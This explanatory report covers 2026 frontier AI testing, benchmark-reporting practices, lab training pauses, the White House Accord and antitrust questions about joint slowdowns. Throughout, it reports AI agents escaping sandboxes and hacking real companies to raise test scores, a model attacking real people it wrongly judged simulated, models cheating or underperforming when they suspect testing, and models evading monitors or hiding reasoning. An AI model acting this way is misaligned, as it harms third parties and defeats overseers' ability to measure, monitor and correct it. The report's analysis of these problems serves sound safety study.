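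Government testers have also had interruptions. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in a July 2026 test acted against real people outside the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, after staff tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

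Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training instead of waiting until just before launch. He argued that a model that pursues harmful goals could do damage inside the lab long before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge during development. Earlier testing would also make testers less dependent on the launch date, but it would require more of the goodwill Chan described, because labs would have to let testers see unfinished models for months.

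### Models that recognise a test

More testing time would do little about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model cheats in 34% of real tasks but in only 7% of tasks it recognises as tests, 1,000 test runs would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5.4% to 8.6%. More runs would narrow the interval around 7% but wouldn't correct the bias, so the estimate would stay far below 34%.

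Those two rates come from an experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line made little difference for the older Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

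OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its success rate a lot if the purpose given was correct, and lowered it a lot if the purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

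This may explain peralice's result. The added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour, which revealed that a test was under way and hinted at its purpose. A model may become more honest if it guesses that honesty is being tested, but it may ignore a warning it would have obeyed in real use if it guesses that the test is of hacking skill. Testers therefore can't correct their scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

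The second kind of mistake can also cause harm outside the test. In the July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is a simulation.

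Labs measure evaluation awareness in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, then had a judge score each transcript of its automated tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the other results.

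AISI's results from December 2026 show that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. This is consistent with Anthropic's much lower figure of 43%, because a model can consider the possibility without letting it affect a choice. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind's own report on Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

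Testers know about such suspicions mainly because models write them down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that a second AI model often checks an agent's actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. This works less well if the agent doesn't write down the important reasoning. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

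AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

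Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

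## 2025 to 2026: benchmark scores at launch and independent tests

High scores in coding or mathematics help sell a model, so labs have a reason to run capability tests under the conditions that suit their own models best. A high score on a test for dangerous skills, by contrast, can delay a launch. Labs also use rankings to taunt one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief AI officer wrote "gemini who?" on X after Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed all of Google's models on a well-known index in September 2026.

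### Choices in a launch table

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026) compares the model with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40 rows of test results. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 in 15 of the 17 rows that have scores for both. OpenAI included two tests that Astra lost, but the newsletter Tech Trenches noticed that the company left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The omission may have hidden a weak result. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on an economically weighted set of tasks.

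The choice of rivals also affects the comparison. Google had released no new flagship for six months, so its only entry was the cheap 3.8 Flash, which has scores in 8 of the 40 rows. OpenAI left Fable out of three biology and chemistry tests because Fable refused most of the questions, so an empty cell doesn't always mean that OpenAI avoided a comparison. In two other rows, the Fable scores come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards, so Fable's customers might get worse results.

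OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", the best result at any thinking setting, regardless of cost. The company had done something similar in December 2024, when it announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI's research chief said this took "aggressive test-time compute settings", and outside testers later got a lower score, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath's development, which the public learned only on the day the company unveiled o3. Fortune (2025) covered the complaints.

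Harness limits can have a large effect on scores. On a test of recent browser flaws, Sol scored 5.5% when the harness stopped it after 300 turns and 11.5% with looser limits. OpenAI published the lower figure and explained the difference in a footnote.

A lab can also count several attempts as one. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, four attempts would have raised its score to

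1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ = 96%

Its actual score was far lower, so many of its failures must have been on tasks it could almost never do. The four-attempt score is relevant for someone who can check each answer and try again, but the single-attempt score is more relevant for someone who needs the first answer to be right.

The Astra figures also kept changing after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's page. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%, and OpenAI's page later gave 87.8% again. These FrontierMath scores are consistent with a 41-problem test, on which the largest fall would be four problems.

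OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate, and some corrections favoured Anthropic. An engineer at Snorkel AI told Forlini that such last-minute changes are normal. Two Stanford researchers were more suspicious. They noted that a lab can quickly re-run a test under new conditions and that better numbers help its marketing. They also said OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without it, readers can't tell whether a fall from 4.2% to 2% is more than chance variation.

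### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

An outside leaderboard should prevent some of these problems, but labs can also choose what to submit. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

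A lead of 20 points therefore means winning about 53% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

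Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if no variant is better than the others. If all 27 of Meta's variants had a true rating of 1,400 and received 2,000 votes each, their measured ratings would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The highest of the 27 would be on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true value, so Meta could expect its best variant to score about 1,416. With three variants, the limit that Singh and colleagues recommend, the expected gain is about 7 points, and with one variant it is zero.

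The operator, LMArena, first replied that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed, because a developer could still choose its best-scoring model and hide the other scores. LMArena argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as the released model receives new votes. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

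This works well against the part of the gain that comes from luck. In the example, 2,000 new votes would roughly halve the 16-point error, and 18,000 would reduce it to less than 2 points. But variants usually differ in their true ratings too. If those ratings also varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best scorer would score about 23 points above the average, and about 11 of those points would be real. New votes would not remove that real advantage, but it is an advantage in pleasing Arena's voters, and the model may be no better at other work.

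In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the Llama 4 model Meta had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that people could download. Meta denied inflating Llama 4's scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini.

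Developers also learn from the prompts and votes their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts. However, 70% is a very large share, and the result doesn't show how many places a lab would climb on Arena itself.

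Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. LMArena disputed some of their findings. According to The Decoder, it particularly rejected the claim that submitting several variants automatically gives a developer an advantage.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

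ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score, and also gives one of 62.7%. Both are for the same set of games, called Semi-Private, but with different harnesses. In the foundation's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the scores at each effort level and the cost of each whole run, rounded to the nearest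 $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

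Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and the most reasoning. OpenAI's 99.9% is the best of six results, while the draft it had sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. Which result OpenAI chose makes little difference here, because all six are so close.

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models, since the standard harness gives them all the same interface. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it, so Astra's score was eight times as high. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which makes Astra's score look almost 13 times as high. OpenAI notes in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but not that Sol ran with the standard one. TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it. It also reported that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every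 level with a harness built by Nvidia. Some of Astra's lead over Opus in OpenAI's table may therefore be due to OpenAI's harness.

The 99.9% score is a fair measure of what Astra can do in these games with features available to any developer through OpenAI's service. Testing with those features isn't obviously less natural than testing without them, since people also remember what they were thinking a few moves earlier. ARC Prize's comparison with people also depends on the adapter. With it, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Neither score shows that Astra has reached AGI, and the foundation says it is not claiming that. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much real work lacks.

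### How rank changes with cost and effort

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines nine of them in its Intelligence Index. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that the index weights four categories equally and that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. In early September, Astra led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2.5 points in OpenAI's table. By the end of the month, after Artificial Analysis had made the index harder, its results showed Astra 12 points ahead.

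On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the index with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led on four of the nine tests but not in coding or office work, so giving those two areas more weight could have lowered its rank. Only selected users had access to Carbon at the time. By 18 November, eight days after Carbon's general release, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Neon had all passed it.

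At its standard price, Carbon cost $7.76 per task, compared with $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra and $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Google charged half price from launch until 30 November, which would bring Carbon down to $3.88. Carbon was therefore cheaper than Astra during the offer and about 24% more expensive afterwards.

Neon's scores and cost varied with its effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 61 points at "xhigh", one more than Carbon, for $6.44 a task. At "high" it matched Carbon for less than half of Carbon's standard cost. Moving from "high" to "xhigh" therefore added one point to Neon's index score and at least $2.56 to the cost of each task. Neon did worse at "xhigh" on GDP.pdf, a test that involves visual reasoning about documents, scoring 28.0% compared with 33.4%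 at "high".

Scores from the same tester can mislead if they come from different dates. On Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, Carbon fell from 59 points in October to 55 in November, and Opus 5.5 had fallen from 62 to 58. The matching declines suggest that the index had changed rather than the models. Neon's 59 points in November therefore put it four points ahead of Carbon, although it only equaled Carbon's October score.

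### Tests of images, sound and video

When Google launched its Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA) in November 2026, it said that most existing tests of office work that include pictures "can be solved with text alone". MKA has 200 private tasks based on files such as building plans, medical scans and maps. The model has to use these files to produce work such as a report or a marked-up image. Each task would take an experienced professional three to eight hours.

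Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 met 57% of the harder criteria, weighted by importance, ahead of Carbon with 54%. Fable cost $31.97 per task and Carbon $6.29. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within ten points of Fable at $1.11 per task. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, notes that Google's technical report treats the top three models as statistically tied. Google's blog post mentioned Carbon's second place and lower cost without naming the winner. Google designed the test, so its model's high rank deserves some caution, though the company published a result in which a rival came first.

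Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks about scientific images, with three attempts at each. A model's score is the share of tasks it got right all three times, and Carbon led with 64%. This measure is much stricter than counting success "within four attempts". A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three tries 99% of the time, but all three times only 51% of the time. Using tools more often to examine an image didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often.

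Coding tests remain more developed. A program can check code by running it, whereas MKA relies on an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to judge the finished work. Coding also makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index, while none of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is specifically for sound or video. OpenAI's 40 rows of results for Astra don't include any such tests either, though they do include tests of reading screens and sheet music. METR's time horizons also come mostly from software tasks.

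Video tests often ask one question about one clip that contains the answer, according to *视频AI考90分是真本事，还是题目太简单了？* (2026), an article republished by Sina. A model can do well on such a test even if it can't follow events over several hours or combine what it sees with information from elsewhere. Buyers therefore have much less independent evidence about how well Gemini handles long recordings or live conversations than about how well it writes code.

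## 2026: restricted releases, pauses and government checks

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of how well it could hack. The model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The table lists the main delays that followed.

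| Start | Lab | What it held back | How long | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, except for selected organisations | 63 days, until it released a similar model with safeguards | Hacking ability |
| June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Reportedly about 19 days | US export controls |
| August | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Until 3 September | Possibly "critical" hacking ability |
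| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | A sandbox escape and signs of misalignment |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 18 November | Risk of unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, except for selected users | 13 days | Early access for cyber defenders |
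| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, except for selected users | 13 days | Early access for cyber defenders |

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic probably risked little by delaying a wider release of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A two-month restriction would have used less than a third of that lead.

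On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic then reportedly suspended Fable 5 for about nineteen days after the US imposed export controls. If those reports are right, this was the only interruption in the table prompted by government action rather than a lab's own decision.

Five days before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It said Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight. Anthropic can consistently call for a pause and still release models if it believes that a lab pausing alone would only fall behind. But any lab that believes this has a reason to keep releasing models until the others agree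 to pause.

### Government checks before release

According to Axios, Mythos led the Trump administration to become a gatekeeper for new models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the evaluations, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

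On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Competition seems to have shortened the period. Trump had cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

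The review is voluntary, although the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also describes it as "requiring" developers to submit their systems. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House went through the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, under rules that protect their intellectual property and guard against leaks. The threshold for including a model is classified, so if a lab releases a model without a review, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the review or didn't need one.

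The 30-day government review was longer than the gap between some releases in 2026. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7 Flash, so to give the government the full 30 days, it would have had to submit 3.8 Flash ten days before it released 3.7 Flash. Labs can fit such a review into the schedule of a rare flagship more easily than into monthly updates, though many updates may fall below the threshold for review.

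### The July statement and OpenAI's first pause

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

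That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording. The signatories had reason to stress the pressure because they wanted the government to act. Still, they came from four rival companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so their statement is better evidence of a shared problem than one company's public argument.

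In August the two leading labs disagreed about whether their own models called for a pause. On 14 August Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety work. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they acted against OpenAI's intended goals.

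OpenAI had also slowed the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework applied this label to a model that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It required OpenAI to stop developing such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

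A lab that can't rule out a capability level hasn't shown that its model has reached it. To rule out the critical level, the lab needs a task that any model at that level could do and its own model can't. Suppose a model solves 49 of a lab's 50 hacking exercises. This shows the model is at least that capable, but if no exercise is as hard as hacking into a bank, the lab still doesn't know whether the model could do that. Harder exercises are expensive to build, and a model that detects that it is being tested may not show everything it can do.

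OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the training pause, the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google released new models. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, which was convenient for a company whose model may have reached the top threshold. But OpenAI's view that the old rules were out of date is believable, since its agents had by then attacked real companies.

### The second pause

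*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that, at a staff meeting, Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival labs. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and resumed on 1 October. According to its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*,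 the new safeguards include running frontier training without live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

During the pause, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model gave up less easily on tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that strength against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The two are hard to separate because persistence may lead an agent that can't log in to a website to look for the same information elsewhere, or to break in. Of the delays in 2026, this one shows most directly that a lab's safety staff could stop a particular release.

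### The White House Accord

The day after that announcement, 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that each company should have:

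- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems

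The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice.

The outside auditor and the board committee are the most useful parts for resisting release pressure because they involve people who don't run the product launch. It is harder to keep information from a board committee that hears directly from an auditor. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked into other organisations' systems.

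However, Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the text contains no penalties and sets no limit on how fast labs develop their models. His economic model predicts that the text will not slow the race. Companies also don't have to publish the audit results. A lab could therefore satisfy all four layers and release a new model every three weeks without telling customers what its auditor found.

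The Accord creates no legal duties now and leaves open whether its steps should one day become law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. Basu also notes that on the same day OpenAI launched products meant to act more independently and for longer, including a new personal assistant.

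### Staged access and the tests on Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the signing and gave it first to a small group working on cyber defence. Such a head start is meant to let defenders use the model to search their own software for flaws, then write and distribute fixes before attackers can use the same model.

The benefit depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day and writes a repair in five days, and its customers take another 30 days to install it. With Argon's 13-day head start, those customers would still be exposed for 22 days after general release. With the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, they would all have been protected four weeks before the public got a similar model.

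A head start also achieves less if attackers can already use a rival's model. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in April, so limiting access to it probably kept a new ability away from most attackers. When Google restricted Argon, GPT-6 Astra had already been on sale for almost a month. If Astra was as good at hacking as Argon, attackers didn't have to wait. A second model could still help defenders by finding flaws that Astra had missed.

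Google DeepMind calls its programme for trusted users Fairwind. The company's safety report on Argon covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, which outsiders also tested. It also assesses loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model, and whether Argon could automate AI research. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of that research, although some parts of it were becoming automated with people still involved. This finding is directly relevant to the July statement, which was about slowing automated AI development.

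Google had little reason to assume that Argon would stay below its danger thresholds, since even the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash had passed the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons. The Argon report includes tests of how well the model's safeguards cover these two areas and resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass them). It lists no such tests for manipulation. This suggests that Google was relying on safeguards mainly against cyberattacks and weapons, where it could be less sure that the model itself was incapable of serious harm.

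### Whether the pauses resisted release pressure

OpenAI slowed Astra and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra while it was competing for customers and investors, so it does not always give in to pressure to release models. But the pauses harmed OpenAI less than it might seem.

A pause in training delays future models, but the company can still sell and release those it has already trained. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days into its second pause, and GPT-6.1 Sol around the end of the month. Customers had to wait for the new top tier, but most could still buy another new model.

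OpenAI also lost little ground to its rivals. Between its announcement of 18 August and the end of that month, neither Anthropic nor Google released a new flagship. Fable 5.1 came out only two days before Astra. During the second pause, Anthropic released the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Argon but gave it only to selected users. An eleven-day pause is also short compared with the months it takes to develop a base model. If a lab spends 300 days on a new generation, such a pause sets it back by less than 4%, provided that it resumes at full speed.

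OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity in September, and Siddiqui reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company already turning customers away loses fewer sales by delaying its next model. OpenAI also had to keep its researchers. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, had recently left, as had several others who worked on safety or ethics. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He thought how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

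The safety concerns had a real basis. OpenAI's models had broken out of test environments, and the company changed how it trains them. But the evidence shows only that a leading lab can pause for a few weeks after an alarming incident. No lab in 2026 kept a finished flagship off the market for several months while losing customers to a rival's better model, which would have been a harder test. Anthropic came closest in length when it held back Mythos Preview, but it was in a strong competitive position at the time.

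### Competition law

A joint pause would remove much of the commercial cost of stopping, because no lab would fall behind the others. It would also expose the labs to lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. They want to represent paying users across the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the labs illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, making subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the executives' replies to Amodei and the July statement.

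The relevant law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without this weighing, because they are so likely to be harmful. These usually include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, and a promise to delay new models looks a lot like a restriction of output.

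Felstead applies these rules to four ways of pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. A lab that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did, faces little legal risk, even if public pressure influenced its decision, because it has made no agreement. Labs that sign a contract to pause whenever one of them finds a dangerous ability run a considerable risk of *per se* condemnation. If a law requires all labs to pause, they can comply without breaking competition law.

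The remaining proposal, a shared auditor, is legally uncertain. Each lab would contract separately with the same outside evaluator. If lab A's model failed a test, the evaluator would tell labs B and C, and they would have to stop certain work too. The labs would make no direct promises to one another, but A's test result would still restrict what B and C could sell. A court might apply the rule of reason if the tests were independent and objective. Courts have done so for sports leagues, whose teams must agree on common rules before they can offer any matches.

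Even under the rule of reason, a lab might not be able to defend a slower race on safety grounds. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of competition experts, one of whom doubted that courts may weigh safety against a loss of competition. The expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected this defence. A lab that argued for slowing the race to make it safer would be making a similar argument.

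Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the labs didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin work. AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means protecting established companies from new competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The summary above Hanley and Rao's (2026) Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

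One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long record of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which supports the critics. A joint slowdown could also reduce competition by preserving the current leaders' advantage, especially if they chose the rules. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. For instance, the Department of Justice can issue a business review letter saying whether the department currently intends to challenge a company's plan.

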